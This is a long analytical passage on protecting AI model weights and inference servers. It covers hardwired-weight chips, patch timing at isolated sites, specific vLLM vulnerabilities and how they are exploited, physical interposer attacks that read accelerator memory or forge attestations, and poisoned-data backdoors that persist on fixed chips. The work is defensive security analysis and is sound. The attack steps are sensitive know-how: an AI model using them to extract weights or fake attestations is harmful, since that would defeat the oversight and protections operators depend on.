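Taalas, a company in Toronto, has built such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its co-founder Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternatives. At that speed, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would take roughly 0.02 seconds. The chip stores the weights at only 3 or 6 bits each, which makes the answers somewhat worse. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and planned to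 combine the technology with its own accelerators.

Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Taalas's first chip has no secret weights to protect. Li (2025) estimated in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* that hardwiring a model would raise the cost of extracting it from $2,000 to more than $50,000. Nobody has manufactured Li's chip. The estimates come from calculations, simulations and tests of a very small network on a programmable chip.

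The $50,000 estimate is probably too low for this attack. A thief would have to remove the chip's layers one by one, photograph them with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuits. Li expects this to take three to six months and puts the rent for a suitable laboratory at $5,000 to $10,000 a day, so $50,000 would pay for only five to ten days. Renting the laboratory for 90 days would cost at least $450,000.

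Measuring the chip's power use might be cheaper, because weights that never change produce the same pattern every time. The equipment costs about $70,000, although Li notes that recovering billions of weights this way would require new techniques. Even $450,000 is well within the $10 million budget of RAND's OC4 attackers. The owner also has to send the weights to a chip factory as part of the design, and thieves could try to steal them there.

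Li's design would be much slower than Taalas's chip because it leaves part of the calculation to an ordinary processor. That would limit a laptop to 10 to 20 tokens a second, so the same 300-word answer would take 20 to 40 seconds.

Hardwiring a model's weights does not help keep users' prompts secret. The key-value cache changes with every request, so fixing the weights does not remove the need to move that data, as *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The operator still has to protect the cache and the software that handles it.

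The main drawback is that nobody can correct the model once the chip is made. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, every chip will have the resulting backdoor until somebody replaces the chip. On an ordinary accelerator, the operator could load a corrected model file. Bajic says Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into hardware, after which somebody has to install the chips. On Li's figures, 10,000 replacement chips for a model with 7 billion parameters would cost about $4.2 million, including roughly $2.5 million in one-time manufacturing costs.

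The operator can make some corrections without a new chip. Taalas's chip accepts low-rank adapters, small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, and the operator can filter prompts and answers outside the chip. An attacker could tamper with an adapter or a filter, though, so the operator would have to sign and check them like any other software. Li suggests hardwiring 60 to 70 percent of the weights and keeping the rest in rewritable memory, which would allow limited updates.

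Wright and colleagues propose new hardware about once a year, in step with major releases of the leading models. Li had a cycle of one to two years in mind but acknowledges that Llama 3.1 came out only three months after Llama 3. Yearly replacement seems acceptable for a translation device or a toy, but it is less suitable for a public chatbot, where a newly discovered way to get dangerous answers might need correcting within days.

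*Exstill* (2026) describes a compromise in which the chip fixes the model's architecture (the structure of its calculations) but loads the weights from outside. The chip has no inference engine for an intruder to replace, and the owner can correct the model by loading new weights, as long as the architecture stays the same. But a thief could copy those weights from wherever the owner stores them, so the design lacks the protection against theft that Li wanted from hardwiring.

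## Patching a system that is hard to update

RAND's deadlines for installing fixes get shorter as the expected attackers get stronger. At SL1, a production system that cannot easily go offline may wait a month for an update. SL2 allows 21 days for security updates, and SL3 allows seven days for critical ones. From SL2 up, the rules also cover firmware and microcode (the lowest-level instructions in a processor), and a system that misses its deadline loses access until it is updated.

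SL4 and SL5 keep the seven-day deadline but add isolation, which slows every update. The isolated site described earlier, which receives weekly deliveries, could take nine days to install a fix and miss the deadline.

SL4's allowlisting also makes patching harder. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the required security review because they depend on too many other packages. A laboratory would have to do a great deal of work to secure such a platform, or write its own. Its software would then probably differ from the public version, so its engineers would have to adapt each public fix before testing it.

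How much the delay matters depends on who can reach the flaws and how soon attackers start using them.

### Flaws in the software that serves models

vLLM is a widely used open-source inference engine, and Red Hat's commercial AI products rely on it. Five of its recent flaws show that an air gap helps a lot against some attacks and hardly at all against others.

The most serious vulnerability became public on 2 February 2026. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, lists it at 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and notes that the attacker doesn't need to log in. It affects servers whose models accept video. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the attack. The attacker first sends a broken image, and vLLM replies with an error message that contains a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random positions in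 memory to make them harder to attack, and this address cuts the attacker's guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker then sends a malformed JPEG 2000 image, which makes the decoder write past the end of its allotted memory and can let the attacker run code on the server.

Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, and Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it published its description. But any permitted user of an isolated server could send the same two files. An outsider who tricked an employee into uploading them wouldn't see the error message and would probably only crash the server.

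*PYSEC-2026-2018*, an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes another flaw that an attacker can exploit just by sending a request. Versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 of vLLM turned incoming data back into program objects without checking it properly. Anyone with access to the interface could crash the server and possibly run code on it.

Attackers can exploit other flaws only through a connection that ordinary users may not have. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a flaw that is exploited through gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call each other. An attacker who sends a particular mix of requests and cancellations can make vLLM choose a token that doesn't exist, which crashes the engine for every user until it restarts. Red Hat rates this flaw "Important", one step below its highest rating. An air gap keeps outsiders from reaching the gRPC connection, and a gateway that forwards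 only ordinary chat requests also blocks permitted users from it.

The last two flaws can be exploited only if the operator loads a malicious model. vLLM has a setting that stops it from running code supplied with a model, but according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, which has a severity of 8.8, two of vLLM's files overrode this setting and always allowed such code. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a security check written as a Python "assert" statement, which Python skips when it runs in optimised mode. Both flaws pose little risk to an isolated site that imports a few models a year, all from known publishers.

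One delivery may not be enough. The flaw in Rapid7's entry was left over from an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws and was present in version 0.14.1. A site that hurried that version across its air gap to stop the image attack would have needed another delivery to remove this flaw. vLLM had reached version 0.22.0 by June 2026, when it fixed the "assert" flaw. A site that updates every few months therefore has to accept months of unrelated changes with each fix, or add the fix to its old version and test a combination that few others use.

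Attackers exploit flaws in AI software. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 28 flaws in AI products whose first known use by attackers came in the first half of the year. The products include Ollama, which runs models, Ray, which spreads work over many machines, and LiteLLM, a gateway. vLLM is not on the list. VulnCheck, which tracks such attacks, also watched intruders break into servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The intruders stole credentials, probably for OpenAI and Claude accounts, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. An air gap would have kept them out.

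### How soon attackers strike and operators patch

Estimates of attackers' speed differ widely. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the security company Rapid7 found a median of five days for 2025, measured from publication to the flaw's appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). For the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

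Defenders are much slower than the attackers in Rapid7's figures, but not always slower than those in VulnCheck's. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use.

| Measure | Before | Latest |
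|---|---|---|
| Publication to first known attack, median (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Attacked on or before publication day (VulnCheck) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| Publication to CISA's list, median (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days in 2025 |
| Exploitation starting within a week (Rapid7) | | 71% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Time to patch fully, median (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days in 2025 |
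| Flaws on CISA's list that organisations fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% in 2025 |
| Time to patch known exploited flaws, median (Moody's) | | 87 days, in a 2026 report |

VulnCheck's and Rapid7's figures differ partly because they count different flaws. VulnCheck includes every flaw whose first known attack fell in the period, however old the flaw was, and a third of the flaws it counted were in website publishing systems such as WordPress. CISA's list is more selective and included only 12 of 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoy servers.

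The operator of an AI server should probably plan for the shorter times. Even in VulnCheck's data, attackers had used about 39 percent of the 495 flaws within the first month. But a 90-day patch window is close to what Moody's found to be typical, even though it sounds negligent.

AI seems to have affected the number of published flaws before it affected the speed of attacks. VulnCheck reports that the number of published flaws rose 45 percent in six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10 percent. It also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, hardly more than in 2024 or 2025. VulnCheck concluded that AI's effect had been real but modest.

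Those figures stop in June 2026, and later evidence suggests that attacks are getting faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents worked out how to exploit a flaw from a rough idea of what it was, well before the public patch. Open-source developers usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare the fix, but if an attacker can work out an exploit from a rumour, systems can be at risk before the patch is released.

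Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that Verizon collected its data before AI-assisted research took off, so AI does not explain why defenders got slower. More published flaws will still mean more fixes to check, and an isolated site has to check each fix at its staging area.

### The PHP2Shell emergency

In October 2026, a rumour about security flaws in PHP spread before a fix was released. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Researchers found two critical flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in.

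PHP's developers announced they would release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. But word of the flaws had leaked. Several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Some of the world's largest websites said hackers had targeted them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *PHP releases emergency fixes*).

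*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected the advice circulating that day. The fixes covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5, but people suspected that the attack worked on versions as old as PHP 5, which the developers had stopped supporting years before. A site that had kept such a version because it still worked would have had no official fix to install.

By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is too short to judge the damage, because intruders may leave a hidden way back in and return later. Still, the quick release and the temporary closures probably prevented some break-ins.

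For a website on the open internet, a seven-day patch window would have been too long. The sites that limited access briefly gained the protection of an isolated system but lost visitors. Only an attacker already inside an isolated network could have reached an AI server on it during that time, even if its gateway used PHP.

### Counting exposed days

A simple sum can compare fast patching with isolation. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 12 serious flaws become public each year in the software on an AI server. A flaw-day is one day on which an attacker can reach one unpatched flaw:

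flaw-days = flaws per year × patch window in days × share of flaws the attacker can reach

A connected system that takes seven days to patch, with half of its flaws reachable, has 12 × 7 × 0.5 = 42 flaw-days a year. An isolated system that takes 90 days, with 2 percent reachable, has 12 × 90 × 0.02 = 21.6. The isolated system has about half as many flaw-days, even though it takes almost 13 times as long to patch.

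Its advantage disappears, though, once more than about 3.9 percent of the flaws are reachable, because 12 × 90 × 0.039 is about 42. An outsider can reach one serious flaw about every four years at 2 percent, and about every two years at 3.9 percent. One careless connection to another network could easily raise the share that much.

The sum also counts every day after disclosure as dangerous, although a flaw does no harm until somebody attacks it. The next table counts only the days after attacks begin.

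| When attacks begin | Connected, patched in 7 days | Isolated, patched in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before disclosure | 222 flaw-days | 28.8 flaw-days |
| On the day of disclosure | 42 | 21.6 |
| 5 days after disclosure | 12 | 20.4 |
| More than 7 days after disclosure | 0 | Up to about 20 |

With these assumptions, isolation is better than fast patching only if attacks begin within about three and a half days of disclosure. So if AI keeps making attackers faster, the case for isolation gets stronger. It is strongest against attackers who find a flaw before anyone else does, because vendors can't patch flaws they don't know about.

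If a quarter of the flaws need only an ordinary request, a dishonest employee with permitted access has 12 × 90 × 0.25 = 270 flaw-days on the isolated system, compared with 21 on one patched in seven days. An attacker already inside the network may be able to reach nearly all the flaws.

The sum is not weighted by severity, so a flaw that crashes the server counts as much as one that exposes the model weights. It is also not weighted by the number of potential attackers, although a flaw-day on the open internet is probably much more dangerous than one exposed only to 200 vetted employees.

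### The danger of updating everything at once

Faster patching would reduce the flaw-days on any system, but installing every update immediately can cause an outage worse than many attacks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The software tried to read 21 values when it had only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to go to them and delete the file by hand.

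Some customers had tried to avoid this kind of accident by running an older version of CrowdStrike's software, but this didn't help because the company sent its configuration files to every version at the same time. CrowdStrike's August 2024 analysis of the outage also described a fault in the program meant to check these files.

CrowdStrike then started releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It also made the software check the number of values before reading them. Microsoft began changing Windows so that security products could run outside its core, which makes a fault in them less likely to crash the whole computer. It also added a way to repair computers that cannot start.

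An isolated site that took deliveries once a week would almost certainly have heard about the faulty file before installing it. The delay that leaves flaws unpatched also protects against bad updates, much as it does against malicious packages. But if such a site did install a bad file, the repair would be slow, because staff would have to enter a guarded room and work on each server in turn.

Operators of AI servers should therefore test anything that can change how the server behaves, including new rules for a misuse filter, because even a file that contains no code can stop a program from working.

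### Deciding which fixes can wait

An operator who can't install every patch quickly has to choose which to install first. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that requires US federal civilian agencies to base this choice on four questions about each flaw: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or only partial control.

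The answers lead to a deadline of three, 14 or 60 days, or no deadline before the next system upgrade. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that at one large agency 1 percent of cases fell into the three-day group, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Taking a system off the public internet usually allows more time for patching. Tenable, which sells software for managing flaws, calculated in *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* that this step can lengthen the deadlines for 76.7 percent of a system's flaws.

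Isolated systems get no extra time for patching in the most dangerous cases. If attackers are already using a flaw that gives them total control, the agency has three days to fix it, even on a system outsiders can't reach. It must also check whether anyone has already broken in. This seems sensible, since a single infected drive could bring the attack inside.

One reason CISA (2026) gave for the shorter deadlines is that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attack. Agencies have to meet them by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory by the same date. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch.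 PHP2Shell had no patch until the afternoon of 21 October.

runZero, in a commentary co-written by a former CISA section chief, raises a problem with the first question. Suppose a system counts as unreachable because a firewall protects it, and researchers then discover a flaw in the firewall. The system's official status may stay the same although it has become much easier to attack. A strictly air-gapped server avoids this problem, but a server on a private network does not.

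PHP's developers similarly left the fix for a third flaw to a routine release because the flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026). An isolated site could sort its fixes this way and also ask whether a permitted user can trigger the flaw with an ordinary request. CISA's first question covers only outsiders, so the image flaw in vLLM would look less urgent on an isolated server than it is.

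### Shortening the patch window

Once an operator has identified the urgent fixes, it can install them quickly through a pre-approved emergency process. The organisation decides in advance who may declare an emergency, who checks the files and who carries them in. In a plausible four-day schedule, staff download and scan the fix on the first day, test and review it on the second, install it on one server on the third, and update the rest on the fourth. RAND's 24-hour review of changes to the code around the weights fits into the second day.

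In the earlier example, the isolated system had 21.6 flaw-days a year. If the operator recognised every reachable flaw and fixed it in four days, the total would fall to about 1, even if all other fixes took 90 days. If the operator recognised only half of the reachable flaws, the total would be about 11. Sorting flaws accurately can therefore reduce flaw-days more than speeding up every delivery, and it requires far fewer trips. The emergency path works offline, but somebody outside has to watch for new flaws and compare them with an accurate list of the software inside.

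A staged rollout means updating a few servers first and waiting to see whether they fail before updating the rest. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 percent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging also works offline, but only at sites with more than one server. A site with four servers can update one, watch it for a day and then update the other three, though it loses a quarter of its capacity if the first one fails.

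Such a site has an even greater need for a parallel test system, a separate machine with the same software and the same type of accelerator. It should probably sit outside the isolated network and run an open model instead of the secret one, so that engineers can start testing as soon as a fix appears. A small service like Synacktiv's would need another €9,000 graphics card and a computer to hold it. A large laboratory could afford one test server for each type it uses, but not a second data centre. A few test servers would not reveal faults that appear only across a large fleet.

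Removing unused features makes some patches unnecessary. An operator whose service handles only text can leave out the image and video decoders, and the February flaw in vLLM then does no harm. RAND makes this the main theme of SL3 and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's view that for a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". At SL4, RAND wants so little exposed code left that people can review all of it, often by hand. In the example, removing enough features to avoid four of the 12 flaws would cut the isolated system's total by a third, from 21.6 to 14.4 flaw-days.

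Removing software features works especially well for isolated sites because the benefit lasts without further deliveries of patches. Users may still want some of the removed features, such as uploading a photograph or a scanned form. Some features are also hard to remove because other parts of the program depend on them, and an operator who removes them has to maintain a modified version.

With virtual patching, the operator leaves the flawed program unchanged and blocks the attack before it reaches it, usually at a gateway or firewall. During the PHP emergency, people shared two settings of this kind. One turned off upload progress tracking, and the other rejected the type of request that websites use for file uploads. The person who published them recommended them only for the few hours before the fix. PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard warned that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading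 PHP".

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* likewise offers no adequate substitute for the vLLM update that stops the February attack. A gateway that checked for malicious images would need to decode them, and its decoder might have a similar flaw. Rejecting all images and video would be safer, but users would have to do without them until the update. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) also recommends reducing exposure before a patch arrives, but Qualys sells products for doing so.

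Virtual patching works offline if the gateway is inside the isolated network. A blocking rule may be only a few lines long, so a reviewer can read it in minutes, whereas a new signed software image can take days to build and test. If staff have already approved a switch that turns off image uploads, nothing needs to be delivered, and someone outside can phone the site and tell them to use it.

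## Restricting physical access and repairing the hardware

Someone with physical access to a server can bypass many of its network and software restrictions. Operators can prevent this by keeping people out, but someone has to go in to repair hardware when it breaks.

### What a person at the machine can do

The simplest way to steal a model is to pull out the drive that holds it. A drive holding a 1 TB model fits in a pocket, and a cap on network egress doesn't stop someone from carrying it out. Encryption makes the drive useless to the thief if the key is kept elsewhere, but other kinds of physical access are harder to defend against.

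| Action | What an attacker can gain | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a drive | Stored weights, logs and users' data | Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere |
| Plugging in a device | Control of the server, or a hidden radio link | Disabled ports and inspections |
| Watching the link between the host and the accelerator | Weights as they load | Encrypted links |
| Reading accelerator memory | Weights and users' data, both unencrypted | Tamper-resistant chips |
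| Swapping a part | A lasting way back in | Inspection and proof of each part's identity |
| Cutting the power | An outage | Guards and spare capacity |

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that accelerator memory is a good target because a machine serving a finished model loads the weights once and keeps them there for as long as the service runs, whereas weights keep changing during training. Even confidential computing only controls which programs may read this memory and leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights for every token would be too slow. An attacker who probes the hardware directly may therefore get the weights in readable form. The link that carries the weights to the accelerator is also exposed if it isn't encrypted. In an earlier study, Hermes, a device that only listened to this link captured enough data to rebuild a neural network exactly.

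As a partial defence, Jain and colleagues shuffle the weights and scatter them around the memory, so that a stolen copy is scrambled for anyone without the serving software's map. The model runs at nearly full speed and needs no new hardware. But an attacker who controls the operating system can also read the map, and the team aims only to make theft harder. They report that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times and that most inference runs without it.

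### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Cloud companies offer confidential computing as protection even from their own staff. Since 2025, researchers have broken it several times with cheap home-made hardware. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the server. The attacker generally also needs control of the server's operating system, so an administrator working with a repair technician could carry out the attack, but a dishonest cleaner could not do it alone.

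The attacks exploit two gaps in how server processors encrypt memory. First, the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an eavesdropper can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. Second, the processor cannot check whether encrypted data is the latest version. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an earlier Intel design for personal computers did not have the first gap because its encryption changed with every write. Intel dropped that protection when it expanded the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB for servers.

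In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a circuit board costing less than 50 euros to access memory that the processor should have protected. It worked on both Intel and AMD servers and left no trace. A year earlier, the Leuven team had broken AMD's protection with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM, according to SecurityWeek. The manufacturers fixed the BadRAM flaw in software but could not fix the Battering RAM flaw that way.

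At about the same time, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that only observed memory traffic. Intel (2025) explains that the team built a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original data. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

A month later the WireTap team had an attack that worked on the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. From a fully updated Intel server, they extracted the key used to certify its attestations. With that key they could sign a false attestation for any computer. They also passed off another machine's Nvidia attestation as their own. A chatbot's users would have seen proof that the model was running under Nvidia's protection when it was unprotected.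 Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report that the attack takes three minutes.

For the most recent attack, *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a board that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel's newest system, TDX, they read the protected memory of another customer's virtual machine. They also forged the attestation of their own virtual machine, which would let an attacker make a backdoored machine look trustworthy. TDX's stronger optional mode doesn't prevent the forgery.

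Earlier attacks on DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. The attacker needs physical access only once, briefly, and does everything else through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers are publishing their designs and code, so later attackers will not have to repeat the engineering.

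| Attack | Published | Cost of parts | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | $10 | AMD's protection, since fixed |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel's and AMD's protection on DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel's and AMD's protection on DDR5; Nvidia's attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel's and AMD's protection on DDR5; Intel's attestation |

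The DDRop price is for one unit from a batch of ten and excludes labour and research. Even so, all four attacks are within the budget of RAND's OC2 attacker, a single capable hacker with up to $10,000. The difficulty of getting into the building protects most servers from these attacks.

### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD has, however, fixed another physical attack that it considered out of scope. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released fixes in December 2025 after academics found a way to run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's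 chips.

The difference is probably that AMD could correct that flaw with an update. The memory encryption is part of the processor's circuitry, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change it. They expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. Servers bought today will therefore have the weakness until somebody replaces them.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers or other tenants, but not for one who wants protection from the data centre's owner. Companies often advertise confidential computing as offering that protection. Thiergart and colleagues note in the SL5 draft that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and they list this among the gaps that accelerator makers have to close. They want tamper protection for the accelerator's computing cores and memory.

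Some manufacturers are working on tamper resistance. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into its silicon. But this protection is for AMD's Versal family of programmable chips, not the accelerators that run most large models.

According to Chuang and colleagues, after TEE.fail some services began to require proof that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. This keeps out a stranger who runs a tampered server at home, but customers must again trust the cloud company, at least to guard its data centres. Confidential computing still greatly reduces the number of people they have to trust, from everyone who can administer the server remotely to those who can also physically reach it.

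### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic serves its Claude models from data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so people it does not employ can reach machines that hold its weights. In November 2025 this led to a public dispute over the company's ASL-3 Security Standard, the rules it had adopted for Claude Opus 4. In the standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but made an exception for "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

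A critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. If a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies approved a theft, that company's specialists could get almost unlimited time with the machines, alter the access records and, in the critic's view, copy the weights without much difficulty. Everyone the critic asked took "insiders" in the policy to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would fall under the exception. If the exception covered everyone with access to the machines, it would apply to more like 2,000 to 3,000 people.

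A senior security official at Anthropic said that the company applied the same protections in its partners' data centres as everywhere else. Another employee said that theft backed by a partner's executives was outside the standard's scope, and later explained that this exception was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, some of whom worked for partners. The employee said that the standard did cover cloud workers who could touch the machines but were not authorised to access the weights, and believed Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee admitted to not knowing every detail, or why the definition referred to systems instead of weights, and promised to argue for clearer wording.

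Others thought the scenario far-fetched, because an executive who ordered such a theft would risk going to prison and damaging the company's reputation. The critic agreed that it was unlikely, estimating a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would find an attempt worthwhile within a year. But the critic objected that Anthropic had promised protection against capable espionage teams without making an exception for those with the easiest access.

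The critic has the better case on the wording. The standard listed internal employees separately from corporate espionage teams, and few readers would guess that "insiders" included another company's staff. The technical question is harder to settle. One of Anthropic's defenders pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which have no login that would let Amazon's staff read customers' data, even for maintenance. An outside security firm had found no gaps in them. The critic replied that restricting logins does not stop someone with unlimited access to the hardware. The interposer attacks make that reply more plausible, but they were demonstrated on Intel's and AMD's protections, not on Nitro, and nobody is known to have stolen Claude's weights from a partner.

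RAND's security levels suggest that laboratories will eventually have to stop relying on ordinary cloud data halls. At SL4, RAND calls for storing the weights separately from other systems and doubts that a standard cloud service can do this. A laboratory could rent or build a dedicated hall with its own guards. Either option would leave fewer places to run the model, so some users would be further from the nearest one.

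### The SL5 rules for buildings

Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on ICD 705, the directive that US intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for their most sensitive information. Everything connected to the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, an enclosure whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around the ducts and cables that pass through it. The walls have to muffle sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and those windows must not open and must block radio waves and the view from outside.

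Radio shielding keeps the computers' emissions inside, and separate power equipment stops anyone from learning about the calculations by measuring the electricity supply. No wireless devices are allowed, so keyboards, sensors and telephones need cables. The racks that hold the weights have their own shielding. Motion detectors cover the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material is in the open, or 15 where it is locked away.

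People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors and sensors that check that nobody has slipped in behind an authorised person. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' engineers and staff with the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort, and somebody has to log everything they do.

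These rules would make an interposer attack much harder, because a technician who needs a few minutes alone with a server would have to deceive or recruit both companions. But they don't help if someone tampered with the server before it arrived. De Meulemeester and colleagues list swapping in modified memory modules during shipping as one way an attacker could get access. The SL5 draft therefore also calls for physical inspection and tests for counterfeit or altered components. Parts installed during repairs need the same checks.

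The draft lets a laboratory apply only some of the intelligence rules, depending on whether it is worried only about theft of the weights and keys or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, does a lot to protect a conversation about how to train the next model but little to protect a terabyte file.

### The labour cost of escorted repairs

Repairing a fault in an ordinary data centre may take one technician and a spare part. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators and 5 percent of them fail each year. If each of the 500 repairs takes two hours, a technician working alone would spend 1,000 hours a year on them. Under the SL5 rules, a vendor's technician would need two cleared companions, which would raise the total to 3,000 person-hours. A technician with the highest clearance would need only one companion, for a total of 2,000 person-hours.

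At $100 an hour, the 2,000 extra hours cost $200,000 a year. The site's accelerators are worth $300 million if each costs $30,000. Vetting the companions and keeping them available at night would add to the labour cost, but it would still be small compared with the cost of the hardware.

The 5 percent is an assumption, because operators rarely publish how many accelerators they replace. One older figure comes from Meta, which reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of them and faulty accelerator memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9 percent a year. The true replacement rate was presumably lower, since restarting a chip can clear some faults.

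Software handled nearly all of Meta's interruptions, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. An isolated site can run the same kind of software, which detects a fault, takes the machine out of service and moves its work to other machines, so staff don't have to enter the room until they replace the part.

### The cost of waiting for the next visit

Limiting visits to one a quarter might seem harmless, since only about 1.25 percent of the accelerators would fail in between. But accelerators usually sit in servers of eight, and a model spread across all eight may stop when one of them fails. If *f* is the annual failure rate, *n* the number of accelerators in a server and *T* the time since the last visit in years, the share of servers with at least one failure is:

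share idle = 1 − e^(−f × n × T)

With f = 0.05, n = 8 and T = 0.25, the result is 9.5 percent, or about 119 of the site's 1,250 servers. The next table assumes that each visit repairs everything and that an accelerator-hour is worth $2.

| Visits | Servers idle just before a visit | Accelerators idle on average | Lost computing time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.8% | 38 | $0.7 million |
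| Monthly | 3.3% | 165 | $2.9 million |
| Quarterly | 9.5% | 484 | $8.5 million |
| Yearly | 33% | 1,758 | $31 million |

With quarterly visits, a site would lose computing time worth about 40 times the $200,000 for companions. It would save some labour, because two cleared people could watch several technicians at once. With four technicians at work, the annual total would fall from 3,000 person-hours to 1,500, saving $150,000, but two people might not watch four technicians very carefully. On these assumptions, a site should allow frequent visits and spend the money on supervision.

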